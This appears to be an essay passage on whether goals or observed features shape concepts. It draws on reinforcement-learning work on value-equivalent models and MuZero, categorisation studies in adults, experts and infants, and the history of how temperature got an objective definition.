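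In *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task*, Song, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) looked more directly at how rats represent this kind of task. They warn that experimenters often assume animals see a task the way experimenters do, and they found that the rats generalised little from one kind of trial to another. This is awkward for the goal-first view, because the amount and delay of the reward depended on the well and not on the odour, so a rat that grouped trials by reward should have used what it learned on forced trials when it had a free choice. A defender could answer that the odours did matter to the rats, since the wrong well gave no reward on a forced trial. But the finding at least shows that researchers can't infer an animal's states from the rewards in an experiment.

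### Models that keep only what matters for reward

Engineers can get closer to a purely goal-shaped representation than anyone can with rats. Many reinforcement learning systems plan using a model that predicts what will happen after each action. Engineers commonly train the model to predict the next state or observation, whether or not its details will matter. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a system with limited capacity should use that capacity to represent what matters for planning.

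In planning, the system mainly uses the model to calculate how good each state is:

updated value of s = average of [r + γ · v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v(s′) is the current estimate of that state's value, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and value function in those sets.

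For example, suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and the agent expects 10 points from either. A model in which the door always leads to the red room is false, but it is value equivalent to the true model because both give an average value of 10. Now suppose the agent must also plan with a second value function that values the red room at 10 and the blue room at 0. Under this function, the true model gives an average of 5 and the false one still gives 10, so the two models are no longer value equivalent.

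Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As one adds policies and value functions, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. In a world with ten states and four actions whose rewards are already known, four policies and ten value functions are enough if they differ in the right ways. This gives the feature-first view some support, because an agent with varied enough purposes would need the same model as one that only wanted to describe the world. A later theorem about agents that can pursue many goals supports the same conclusion. But the proof assumes that the agent can represent the true model. If it can't, no model it can represent will serve every purpose, and it has to give some of them up. Grimm and colleagues also show that a limited system trained to predict the next state can miss a model that would have been perfect for its task.

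The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020 and which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. One of its networks turns the board or screen into a hidden state. Another predicts the next hidden state and the reward after a possible move, and a third predicts the value of a hidden state and which moves are promising. Training compares these predictions with the actual rewards, later results and the moves MuZero's search favored. It never requires the hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the screen. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) says the hidden space has "no direct semantic association with the environment state". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual justification, that a model can be bad at reconstructing pixels and still good for making decisions, while a visually accurate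 one can miss what affects the reward.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examines what MuZero's hidden states contain by training versions of MuZero together with a decoder, a network meant to redraw the board or screen from the hidden state. In Go, the decoder put the stones in the right places. In Atari games it mostly got the outlines right, but it left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman.

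MuZero probably kept track of the ball in Breakout, even if the decoder left it out. The ball is highly relevant to the goal, because the player scores by hitting bricks with it. The version with the decoder still scored about 359 points, against 383 for the version without it, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball somehow. A ball is only a few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's error. The Go result is also inconclusive, because every stone may matter to who wins, so a goal-shaped representation would keep the stones anyway. Using the decoder also trained the hidden states to preserve the picture, which ordinary MuZero training does not do.

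*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) instead tested the model by its predictions of reward. The study trained dozens of MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The models were accurate a step or two ahead, but their errors grew as they predicted further ahead, even for the agents' own way of playing. The errors were larger still for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to choose. When the agents had to plan without guidance from their learned habits, planning worked to some degree for the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks.

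MuZero's representation therefore falls short of what its goal requires. A fully value equivalent model would evaluate bad moves as accurately as good ones, because an agent needs to identify the bad ones. What MuZero learned depended on both its goal and the actions it had taken. Similarly, a gardener who has only pulled weeds by hand may not know which ones a hoe would kill.

### When the goal changes

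If goals shape a learner's representations, those representations should be wrong for a new goal. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) demonstrates this with simulated combination locks, each with 125 possible dial settings. One agent grouped settings from which it could expect the same future reward, which were roughly those equally far from opening the lock. On a lock with a different combination, other settings were close to the solution, so the grouping did not help and the agent learned no faster than one that started from scratch.

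Another agent grouped settings only if the same actions would always lead to the same rewards. It learned to ignore the right-hand dial, which left 25 groups, and it did much better on a new lock. This grouping still depended on reward, since the agent could ignore the dial only because it didn't affect reward. But the grouping kept facts about how the lock worked that the other agent had merged into a single measure of how well things were going. An agent that had learned to ignore the right-hand dial would presumably struggle with a lock that used it. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020) develop the same contrast in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*.

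Like the grouping that failed, telic states put equally good experiences together. Amir and colleagues accept that a new goal brings new states, and would say that an agent should rebuild them. That is reasonable if rebuilding takes little effort, but it takes a lot if the agent has discarded information that it now needs and would have to gather again.

One possible fix is to also train the system to predict features that don't affect its reward. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tried this with MuZero in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, adding self-supervised objectives such as reconstructing the image or recognising which later frame could follow from the present one. These objectives helped in video games with unfamiliar levels, where the layout changed but coins were still good and walls still solid. They helped less when a simulated robot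 arm that had practised 45 tasks had to perform new ones. So the extra features helped MuZero pursue familiar goals in unfamiliar places but did little to help it pursue unfamiliar goals. Perhaps MuZero had the features it needed but had not learned how to use them.

More recent theory has a similar limit. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that states grouped by the outcomes of actions can transfer optimally from one task to another. The theorem allows the surroundings to change between tasks, but it assumes that both tasks give each outcome the same weight in the reward.

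### What the theory takes for granted

The main objection to the theory of telic states is that it needs observations and actions before it can define a goal, because a goal ranks distributions over sequences of observations. The walker can split her routes by whether they pass the café only if she can already recognise a café. In the rat study, one of the basic observations is "short delay", which already groups many waits of slightly different lengths. On this objection, the theory explains how goals rearrange existing concepts, but not where those concepts came from.

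Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining perception and action. They reply that goals may explain those too, and cite research on "motivated perception", in which what people want affects what they see. For example, a thirsty person might be quicker to mistake a shimmer on the road for water than someone who has just had a drink.

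This reply shows that perception isn't neutral, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The thirsty person can mistake the shimmer for water only if they can already see things as water. And if goals create the observations, they can't also be rankings of those observations, or the definition would be circular. They would have to be rankings of something simpler that the body supplies, like the response of nerve endings to heat. Amir and colleagues (2025) seem to accept something like this when they write that "sensorimotor primitives" and the causal structure of the world constrain how an agent constructs its states.

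Telic states also differ from concepts. "Fire" is a class of things, while the telic state of somebody who wants to be warm is a class of distributions over whole experiences. To get from that telic state to the concept of fire, she has to find out what her warm evenings had in common, and fires will be among the answers only because they regularly give off heat. She has to discover that regularity by observation, much as the feature-first view describes, although her goal guides her search.

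A telic state may also group together situations that call for different actions. Suppose the walker reaches a corner where the café is two minutes to her left, and on another day reaches one where it is two minutes to her right. Both walks are going equally well, so they could belong to the same telic state, but she needs to turn in different directions. Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose its actions by estimating which telic state it is in, though they concede that this loses information and may not be optimal. MuZero avoids the problem because it is trained to predict good moves, as well as value, from each hidden state.

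### Judging a new ontology by its results

Goals could have a more modest role, as a test of concepts that the agent got from somewhere else. Suppose an agent evaluates a situation by adding up the values of the concepts that apply to it:

value of a situation = Σ V(c) · f(c)

Here V(c) is how good or bad the agent considers concept c, and f(c) is how strongly the concept applies. If the agent were standing a few yards from a lion, "tan", "lion" and "danger" would all apply, and "danger" would account for most of the total. The agent picks the action with the best expected total. Adopting a new concept is also an action, so the agent can evaluate it in the same way, by predicting how it would act with the concept and how good the results would be.

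A gardener might consider dividing weeds into those with deep taproots and those with shallow roots. She predicts that with this distinction she would dig out the first kind and hoe the second, so fewer weeds would grow back and she would get more lettuces. That makes the distinction worth having, however she came to notice the roots, and she can check her prediction by counting the lettuces.

The test is limited by her old ontology, because she predicts the results of adopting a concept in terms of the concepts she already has and scores them by what she already values. This works for taproots, because the benefit is more lettuces. But suppose somebody offers her the concept of an endangered insect, and she has only ever thought of insects as pests. Her forecast will include the lettuces she would lose by leaving the insect alone but no benefit, so she will reject the concept. She might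 have been glad of it afterwards, but the test doesn't count values that she would acquire only by adopting it.

This conservatism has advantages. By the same test, someone who cares about other people would refuse a pill that made her stop caring, even though she would be content after taking it. And the circle need not be vicious if the agent builds its ontology in small steps, using each version to judge the next. But the first version has no earlier one to judge it, so it probably comes from something like Quine's innate standards of similarity.

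## What people group by, and in what order

Most of what psychologists know about how people group things comes from adults, usually university students rating or sorting the names of familiar objects. In the 1970s the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch used such experiments to develop the best-known feature-first account of human concepts. In the 1980s Lawrence Barsalou challenged it by studying categories that people make up for a purpose. Their work is mostly about which features matter to people. It provides little evidence of whether grouping by features or by goals comes first, because adults have had years to acquire both, so researchers studying the order have to study infants.

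### Categories that follow correlated features

Rosch's account starts from clusters of features that occur together, such as a dandelion's jagged leaves and yellow flowers. She argued that people prefer the categories that best reflect these clusters.

In 1976 Rosch and her colleagues asked people to list the features of broader and narrower categories. According to *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996), people listed an average of 3 features common to all furniture, 9 for a narrower category such as tables, and 10.3 for an even narrower one such as kitchen tables. The largest increase came at the middle level, which Rosch called the basic level. She thought this level reflected natural breaks in the world.

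Rosch also used shared features to explain typicality, or how good an example of its category something is. American students consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. They also confirm faster that a robin is a bird, and are more willing to assume that what is true of robins is true of all birds. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis reported in 1975 that the members people rated as most typical shared the most features with other members of their category and the fewest with members of other categories. On this account, the best example of a bird is close to the average bird, regardless of people's goals.

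Some evidence for this account comes from semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys people's knowledge of what things are. Patients keep their knowledge of typical things longest. When asked to draw animals from memory, some drew a camel without a hump, a rhino without a horn and a duck with four legs. They had lost what was distinctive about each animal and kept, or even added, what most animals share.

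The basic level is less natural than Rosch hoped. Her students treated "tree" and "fish" as basic, whereas anthropologists had found that people in traditional societies favour narrower categories such as "oak" and "trout". If the basic level reflected only natural divisions in the world, both groups should have settled on the same one. An obvious explanation is that people who farm and hunt know and care more about the differences between trees.

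Coley and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing students at Northwestern University with Itzaj Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of Guatemala. They asked, for example, how likely it is that all fish have an enzyme if all trout have it. Both the students and the Itzaj were more confident in conclusions about all trout or all oaks than about all fish or all trees, and no less confident than about narrower groups. So the students, who had little use for trout and knew little about them, relied on the same level of grouping as the Itzaj.

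This is a problem for the view that practical needs determine which level people use for inference. But it does not quite support Rosch either, because the students had probably not observed the features that trout share. Coley and colleagues suggest that the students relied on language. The name "red oak" marks the tree as a kind of oak, which implies that oaks are a group worth knowing about. The students may have borrowed a grouping that other people had made, and the experiment did not examine why those people made it.

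### Categories made for a purpose

The things a family might save from a house fire, such as the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket, have few features in common. The dog has far more in common with wolves than with the other things on the list. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) called categories like this one "ad hoc". They cut across clusters of correlated features, and most people rarely think about them. Barsalou later used "goal-derived" for the wider class that also includes familiar categories, such as diet foods for someone who is always on a diet.

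An ad hoc category, which a person may make up on the spot, can still have better and worse members. Barsalou tested this with 12 students, who read short stories about people with a goal. In one, the Mafia wants to kill a man called Roy who lives in Las Vegas. The students then picked out "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" from six options and ranked all six. They mostly agreed that Roy should change his identity and move to the mountains of South America, and that he should not stay where he was. They were less sure whether moving to Reno counted as an escape.

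Across eight such categories, agreement on the rankings averaged 0.87, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement was easy to reach because the options included obvious non-members, such as getting convicted for murder as a way to make friends. Among clear members alone, agreement was 0.54, still well above zero, so even these categories have better and worse examples.

Barsalou then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine of Rosch's, such as fruit and furniture. In one experiment, 20 students gave the first four examples of each category that came to mind, and in another, 12 students rated how typical various examples were. Kurtz and Gentner (2001), in *Kinds of Kinds*, ran a longer version in which 75 students listed as many examples as they could in four minutes. Another 37 students rated how similar the most common answers were to each other.

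| Measure | Taxonomic | Ad hoc or goal-derived | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers among the 80 given | 20.3 | 37.0 | Barsalou |
| Agreement between two people's typicality ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 | Barsalou |
| Answers per person in four minutes | 23.2 | 19.1 | Kurtz and Gentner |
| Average share of people who gave each answer | 26% | 17% | Kurtz and Gentner |
| Similarity of popular answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | Kurtz and Gentner |

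The difference in the number of answers in four minutes could be due to chance, but the differences in similarity and in how often people gave the same answer were statistically significant. People find it harder to think of members of goal-derived categories, presumably because they have had less practice. But when shown the members, they agree just as well about which are the best examples. Barsalou concluded that people judge typicality the same way in both cases, by comparing each thing with their idea of the category.

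These experiments are weaker evidence about goals than they seem. Several of Barsalou's nine ad hoc categories, including "things that can float" and "things that have a smell", serve no particular purpose, and the students who rated them read no stories that might have given them one. So the ratings show that people can, with or without a goal, handle categories that cut across feature clusters.

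Ad hoc categories are also poor evidence that grouping by goals comes first. The family in the burning house can put the dog and the stereo on one list only because they already have the concepts of a dog and a stereo. Barsalou's later account of how people construct these categories makes this dependence fairly explicit. Someone planning a holiday starts with a general idea of a trip, with the destination left open. She adds conditions, such as being reachable by train, and searches her memory for towns that meet them. She selects towns according to her goal, but she already has the concepts of a town and a train. A defender of the goal-first view could say that people acquired those concepts through earlier goals, but these experiments don't show that they did.

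### Ideals and averages

Barsalou's stronger argument comes from a 1985 follow-up, which compared three explanations of typicality. A thing might be typical because it is close to the average member of its category, close to an ideal, or often encountered as a member of that category. An ideal is the feature value that best serves the category's purpose. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, which hardly any food has. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) summarises the work with the example of clothes to wear in the snow. A down jacket is the best example because it keeps people warmest, and it doesn't have to resemble gloves, boots or any average of them.

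Closeness to the average was the main predictor of typicality in taxonomic categories but had no effect in goal-derived ones. Ideals predicted typicality in both; being nutritious, for example, helped make something a good example of a vegetable. How often people came across something as a member of the category also predicted typicality, at least in goal-derived categories.

Barsalou inferred that taxonomic categories serve goals as well. An ideal, unlike an average, depends on a purpose. If ideals help to determine even what counts as a good vegetable, then people have organised that category partly around what they want from its members, although it looks as though it came from shared features. On this view, "vegetable" and "food for a diet" differ in degree.

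The results fit equally well with the weaker conclusion that ideals and averages both affect how people think about taxonomic categories. People could have formed the category of vegetables from shared features, and later come to see the nutritious ones as the best examples after years of hearing that they should eat them.

Typicality is also an unreliable guide to what makes something a member of a category. Psychologists have found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, such as 3 over 447, even though they know that a number is either odd or not. These ratings don't show that the concept of an odd number is vague or that being small is part of its content. Similarly, nutritiousness could affect how good an example of a vegetable people think spinach is without being part of what makes it a vegetable.

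People's typicality ratings don't necessarily change when their goals do, either. Kim and Murphy (2011) asked people to adopt a different point of view and found that this changed which members of a category they considered ideal, but not which they considered typical. However, a purpose an experimenter has just suggested may have less influence than one somebody has pursued for years, so people who work with a category for a living are a better test.

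### How tree experts sort trees

Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran carried out such a test in 1997 with 24 tree experts from the Chicago area. Five were taxonomists, who mostly worked in research and education. Nine were landscapers, who choose trees to suit a setting, and ten looked after trees in parks. Each expert sorted cards naming the same 48 trees into piles that "go together by nature". The experts then combined their piles into larger groups, divided them into smaller ones, and explained each grouping.

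Most of the groups were taxonomic. Landscapers made the most goal-based groups, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main goal-based group was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of care. The taxonomists made no goal-based groups. The taxonomists and maintenance workers also weighted physical features differently. In terms of the distance formula, wᵢ differed between jobs for the same 48 trees.

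The instruction to group trees "by nature" probably favoured taxonomic groups, and asking which trees would suit a car park might have produced different ones. But Medin and his colleagues also asked the experts to reason from facts about some trees to conclusions about others. The taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned according to the groups they had made, but the landscapers did not. This was sensible, because a fungus that attacks one kind of shade tree may not harm a shade tree of a quite different species. The landscapers had one set of groups for choosing trees and apparently used another to infer what trees are like, which suggests that their professional goals added to a biological classification without replacing it.

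Lynch and her colleagues next asked 24 experts and 20 students to rate each of the 48 species as an example of a tree. Neither group preferred species close to the average, although Rosch's account predicts that both would. The students' ratings depended mainly on whether they had heard of the tree. They placed the Amur maple first, probably because they recognised the word "maple", and the tuliptree last. The experts placed the Amur maple, which is a small tree, 46th.

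The experts preferred tall trees that were not weedy. Their top three were the white oak, the sugar maple and the bur oak, and their bottom three were all small. The eastern cottonwood was the tallest species on the list, but it was also among the weediest and ranked only 29th.

Lynch and colleagues conclude that experience with goals can shape even a taxonomic category, and their results for weediness support this well. A landscaper or park worker who wants a tidy park has a reason to dislike weedy trees. Height is harder to connect to a goal. The researchers included it only after they looked at the trees and noticed that it seemed to matter, and a tree pruner might well prefer short trees. The students' judgments are hard for either side to explain, because they followed neither the average tree nor any purpose.

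Atran found a similar pattern when people sorted 104 pictures of Central American birds. For American students, small perching birds such as sparrows were both the closest to the average and the "truest" birds. The Itzaj Maya also put small perching birds closest to the average, but they picked the wild turkey as a true bird because it is beautiful and has tasty meat. The two groups therefore saw much the same resemblances between birds, and the Maya's interest in turkeys mainly changed which bird they considered truest.

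### Ideals that come from telling things apart

Ideals can affect typicality even when nobody wants anything from the members of a category. Davis and Love (2008), in *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, explain this with a simple model that represents each category by a central point. In the case of diet foods, the point starts at the average number of calories. When the model meets a new food, it calculates how strongly the food activates each category, and it moves the points to reduce its mistakes:

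change in c = η · (t − a) · a · (x − c) / s²

x is the number of calories in the food, c is the category's central point and s is its spread. The activation, a, is high when x is close to c, while t is what the activation should have been, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the central point for diet foods is at 100 calories and the model is given a biscuit with 150. The biscuit is close enough to activate the category, but it is not a diet food, so t is 0. t − a is negative and x − c is positive, so the central point moves below 100. Real diet foods move it back towards their average, but foods like the biscuit are all on the high-calorie side, so the point settles below the true average, nearer to the ideal of zero.

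Davis and Love tested the idea on 188 students at the University of Texas, using blue rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a vertical line. The rectangles belonged to four categories, and the averages of neighbouring categories differed by 6 mm in either height or line position. Some students chose only between categories that differed in height, and others only between categories that differed in line position. Two further groups had to use both height and line position. Afterwards, every student adjusted a rectangle on a screen until it looked like the average member of each category.

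The researchers left out 37 students who had not learned to do better than chance. Among the remaining students who had needed only one dimension, reconstructions on that dimension shifted away from the competing category by an average of about 1.7 mm, more than a quarter of the gap between the categories. On the dimension they had not needed, the average shift was about 0.7 mm in the opposite direction, which the model does not predict. Students also rated rectangles further from the competing category as more typical, mainly on the dimension the students had needed.

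The students in the experiment had no practical use for a tall rectangle. They preferred extreme examples because they had practised telling the categories apart, so Barsalou's finding about ideals does not by itself show that taxonomic categories serve practical goals. The same process may explain why tree experts like tall trees, since a tall tree is the least likely to be mistaken for a shrub. It is a less convincing explanation of the Itzaj's regard for turkeys, which they praised for being good to eat.

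Davis and Love nonetheless describe their result as an effect of goals, and in a sense it is. All the students saw rectangles from the same four categories, and what they remembered depended on which distinctions the task required. If telling category A from category B counts as an epistemic goal, the experiment supports the claim that goals determine which features matter. It gives much less support to the claim that needs like food and warmth determine them.

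Brain imaging provides more direct evidence that value can affect how people group things. Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, scanned volunteers as they learned which fruit various characters preferred. The characters looked like Pac-Man and differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe orientation. Each feature had two options, which made eight characters. But only two of the features mattered at a time, so a volunteer who worked out which one to ignore needed only four groups.

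As the volunteers learned, they increasingly behaved as though they were using the four groups. A region at the front of the brain that computes value helped select the relevant features, partly through its connection with the visual areas. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded volunteers whenever activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for one of the features. The volunteers then became more likely to group characters by that feature. This study is better evidence than the comparisons between experts because the researchers attached value to the feature themselves, whereas people who become landscapers may already have thought about trees differently.

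Even so, the volunteers could see colours and stripes before the experiment began, so attaching value to a feature changed how much weight they gave it rather than creating it. Years of clearing up after weedy trees seem to have affected the park workers in much the same way.

### What infants group

Infants can't sort cards, but they tend to look longer at something new than at more of the same, so psychologists have used looking time to study what seems the same to them. In 1993, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz showed infants of three to four months photographs of a dozen different cats, then a new cat and a dog side by side. The infants looked longer at the dog, although they had seen neither animal before. They had apparently picked up what the cats had in common and noticed that the dog didn't share it.

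In the reverse case, infants who had seen a dozen dogs did not look longer at a cat than at a new dog. This seems odd if infants have a concept of each animal. French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004) attributed it to the photographs, in which the dogs varied more than the cats. If, for example, the cats' noses are all between 4 and 6 mm long and the dogs' are anywhere from 3 to 12 mm, a dog's nose will often be too long for a cat's, but a cat's nose will nearly always be within the range for dogs.

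French and his colleagues trained a small neural network to reproduce measurements of animals, such as the length of their ears and legs. They used the network's error on a new animal to represent how long an infant would look at it. After training on cats, the network made large errors on dogs, but after training on dogs, it made only small errors on cats. This small network was enough to reproduce the infants' behaviour.

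The model also predicted that the effect would reverse if the cats in the pictures varied more than the dogs, and it did when the researchers tested this with infants. This is strong evidence for the feature-first view of these groupings, because only the distribution of features in the pictures had changed. The infants in the two experiments were the same age and presumably had the same needs.

But the infants did not treat all features equally. When researchers put a cat's head on a dog's body in a picture, or the reverse, infants of this age grouped the animals mostly by the head. Watanabe's theorem implies that a learner must have this kind of weighting. Nobody had taught the infants that heads matter, and they had nothing to gain from the animals, so the weighting probably came from an early interest in faces. Quine would have counted that interest among the innate standards.

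Infants may form such groupings even earlier. In 2026 O'Doherty, Cusack and colleagues reported brain scans of more than a hundred two-month-olds looking at pictures. Activity in the infants' visual cortex already differed with the category of the object pictured. Infants that age can't yet reach for or use the objects.

The psychologist Jean Mandler has long objected that groupings like these are perceptual and fall short of concepts. An infant who looks longer at a dog has noticed a difference but may not expect anything of dogs, much as a camera can sound an alarm when the picture changes without having a concept of a burglar. The objection is fair if a concept has to support inference or action.

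In 1996, Mandler and Laraine McDonough tested something closer to inference. They showed 14-month-olds how to give a toy dog a drink from a cup, then let them choose between another animal and a vehicle. The infants gave drinks to other animals, including unfamiliar ones, but hardly ever to vehicles. This is much clearer evidence of a concept, because the infants extended the action to things that looked quite different from a dog. But these infants had spent over a year wanting things and trying to get them, so goals could already have influenced their concepts. The clearest evidence of grouping before goals comes from younger infants, whose groups may not be concepts.

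Mandler's infants are still not an example of goal-first learning. Most of what they knew about animals was what animals do, such as drink and move by themselves. An infant can learn this by watching, without needing anything from an animal.

The same applies to experiments on function, which support the goal-first view less than they first seem to. In 2002 Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman found that 14- and 18-month-olds were better at grouping unfamiliar objects after seeing what the objects could be used for. Function therefore affects which objects infants treat as alike, well before anybody could explain the idea to them. But somebody else was using the objects, and to the infants, what an object does when an adult picks it up is one more thing to observe about it. The result shows that infants use more than colour and shape, which few defenders of the feature-first view would deny. The goal-first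 view would have stronger support if infants grouped objects by function only when they wanted what the objects could do.

Defenders of the goal-first view can also point out that infants have needs from birth. Newborns cry when they are hungry, and they also act in subtler ways to get what they want. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let newborns no more than three days old control a tape recorder by changing the rhythm of their sucking. The infants changed it to hear their own mother's voice more often than another woman's, so they had a goal in the broad sense of the word.

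So no experiment on infants can show that grouping by features begins before the infant has any goals. But the newborns had to recognise the voice to choose it, and they had probably learned to do so in the womb, where nothing they did could make the voice occur. The goal-first view also requires that infants group things according to their goals, not just that they have goals from birth. Four-month-olds distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, although neither hunger nor the wish for company gives them a reason to.

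This is strong evidence against the claim that learners always group things by their own goals before they group them by features. The adult evidence better supports a more modest claim, that goals change how much each feature counts and sometimes lead people to form new groups from concepts they already have. Goals had one or the other of these effects on landscapers, park workers and Cortese's volunteers.

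The stronger claim could still be true of the things infants need most. Pictures of cats are a poor test of whether hunger affects how infants group things. A fairer test would use bottles of several shapes and colours, with milk in some of each, and only a subtle sign, such as a faint smell, to show which were full. Suppose hungry infants learned to group the full bottles together before they learned to group bottles by shape, and infants who had just been fed did not. Then at least one early concept would have started from a goal.

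## How practical concepts get objective definitions

The goal-first view also claims that concepts that start from a goal get objective definitions later. We can test this claim with the history of science, but not with studies of infants, because infants don't define their concepts. Scientists left records of how they used a word and when they changed their minds about it.

Temperature is one of the best-documented cases. People have always had reasons to care about hot and cold, but physicists now define temperature without referring to human comfort. In a 2004 book, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructed the steps in between. NYU's lecture notes, *Inventing Temperature*, go through the book chapter by chapter.

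### From feeling to ranking

People first judged hot and cold by how things felt to the body. On a winter morning, a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, although both are at the same temperature, because metal draws heat out of a hand faster. This sensation is useful to someone who wants to stay warm, because it reflects how fast she is losing heat, but it misleads her about the temperature of the railing.

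The thermoscope, which came into use around 1600, replaced the hand with a fluid that expands as it warms. It has no numbers, so it can show only that one thing is hotter than another. It kept nearly all of the ranking people had made by touch, because the fluid rises in water that feels hot and falls in snow. Without that agreement, nobody would have had a reason to connect it with heat. But it also corrected some judgements. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope gives the same reading anywhere in the basin.

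Chang uses a "principle of respect" to justify trusting the instrument over the sensations that gave people their reason to trust it. Under this principle, a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible but may overrule it. Little is lost by overruling sensation in the basin, because the sensations in the two hands conflict and at least one of them must be wrong anyway.

### Finding fixed points

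To compare a winter in Florence with one in London, experimenters needed to mark every thermometer by something that was always at the same temperature. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman used his own standard. Several early reference points came from daily life or the body. The Accademia del Cimento in Florence used the coldest winter and hottest summer weather, Joachim Dalencé used melting butter, and Isaac Newton used the heat of blood. John Fowler used the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still.

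A thermoscope is good enough to show that a supposed fixed point varies. If the fluid stops at the same mark whenever ice melts, but at a different mark every summer, then summer heat probably varies from year to year. People first trusted the instrument because it agreed with their sense of touch, but it gave them reason to stop using touch and summer heat as standards.

The boiling point of water was harder to standardize. In 1776 the Royal Society set up a committee under Henry Cavendish, which recommended a standard air pressure because the boiling point changes with pressure. Jean-André De Luc had already found a worse problem with dissolved air. He suspected that it made water boil at too low a temperature, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove it. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. In 1869 Georg Krebs heated water to 200°C before it boiled.

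The boiling point remained usable as a temperature standard partly by luck. Ordinary water contains air and ordinary pots are slightly rough or dirty, which makes the water boil near 100°C. Cavendish also advised holding the thermometer in the steam, which stayed close to 100°C even when the water below was several degrees hotter. Around 1880, John Aitken found that steam can cool below that point without condensing if the air contains no dust. The steam standard was objective in the sense that instrument makers could apply it without asking what anyone wanted heat for, but it worked only because they didn't filter the dust out of the air.

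### Numbers between the points

An instrument maker with two fixed points can mark one 0 and the other 100, and divide the distance between them into 100 equal steps. This assumes that the fluid expands by the same amount for each degree. Water does not, since it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C. Mercury might, but Barwich and Chang (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, point out that testing this seems to require an already trusted thermometer.

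De Luc tried to escape the circle by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, expecting the mixture's temperature to be halfway between. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, halfway was 40, and the NYU notes give his mercury reading as 38.6. Other liquids were further off, so he chose mercury. But his method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which nobody could check without a thermometer either.

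In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. Physicists came to use gas thermometers as their standard and corrected mercury thermometers to match. The correction kept the fixed points and the order of the readings but changed the readings between the fixed points.

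Agreement between methods also decided how scientists measure high temperatures, though the problem began as a practical one. The porcelain maker Josiah Wedgwood needed to know how hot his kilns were. They were too hot for mercury-in-glass thermometers, so he measured how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Scientists later dropped his method because several others, such as timing how long a hot object takes to cool, agreed reasonably well with each other but not with the clay. Potters still put small ceramic cones in their kilns and watch for them to bend, because a cone responds to both temperature and time, and a pot is affected by the combination.

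### Absolute temperature

By 1848 gas thermometers worked well. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* that physicists had "as complete a practical solution of the problem as can be desired". He still wanted a scale that didn't depend on how any particular substance behaves.

By 1854 he had found one in the theory of heat engines. An ideal engine takes in an amount of heat Q₁ at a high temperature T₁, turns some of it into work, and gives out the rest, Q₂, at a lower temperature T₂. Thomson defined the ratio of the temperatures as the ratio of the amounts of heat:

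T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

The ratio is the same for every ideal engine, whatever it is made of. Between boiling water and melting ice, it is about 1.366. If we also keep 100 degrees between those two points, melting ice must be at 100 ÷ 0.366, or about 273 degrees above zero. The new scale therefore kept the old size of a degree but moved the zero, which made ratios of temperatures meaningful. On this absolute scale, 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C. The Celsius readings differ by a factor of two only because of where that scale puts its zero, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

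Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show absolute temperature, and that physicists could estimate how far real gases depart from the ideal by measuring how they cool when they expand. That measurement requires a thermometer, so later physicists used uncorrected gas readings to calculate a first set of corrections, then used the corrected readings to calculate better ones. The NYU notes compare this process to Newton's method of approximation, which refines a guess of 1.5 for the square root of 2 to 1.4167 and then 1.4142. The comparison is imperfect because a thermometer reading cannot be checked against the true temperature the way 1.4142 can be checked by squaring it. Chang therefore judges progress by virtues such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, rather than by closeness to the truth.

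Temperature got its objective definition about 250 years after the thermoscope, so the goal-first view is right about the order here. The case gives less support to the rest of the view. The process started with sensations, which a feature-first theorist can count as observed features, and Thomson took the last step after the practical work was largely done. The practical concept also did not turn into the objective one, and people still use both. Weather forecasters, for example, still report wind chill, which is closer to what a hand feels on the railing.

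### Explication

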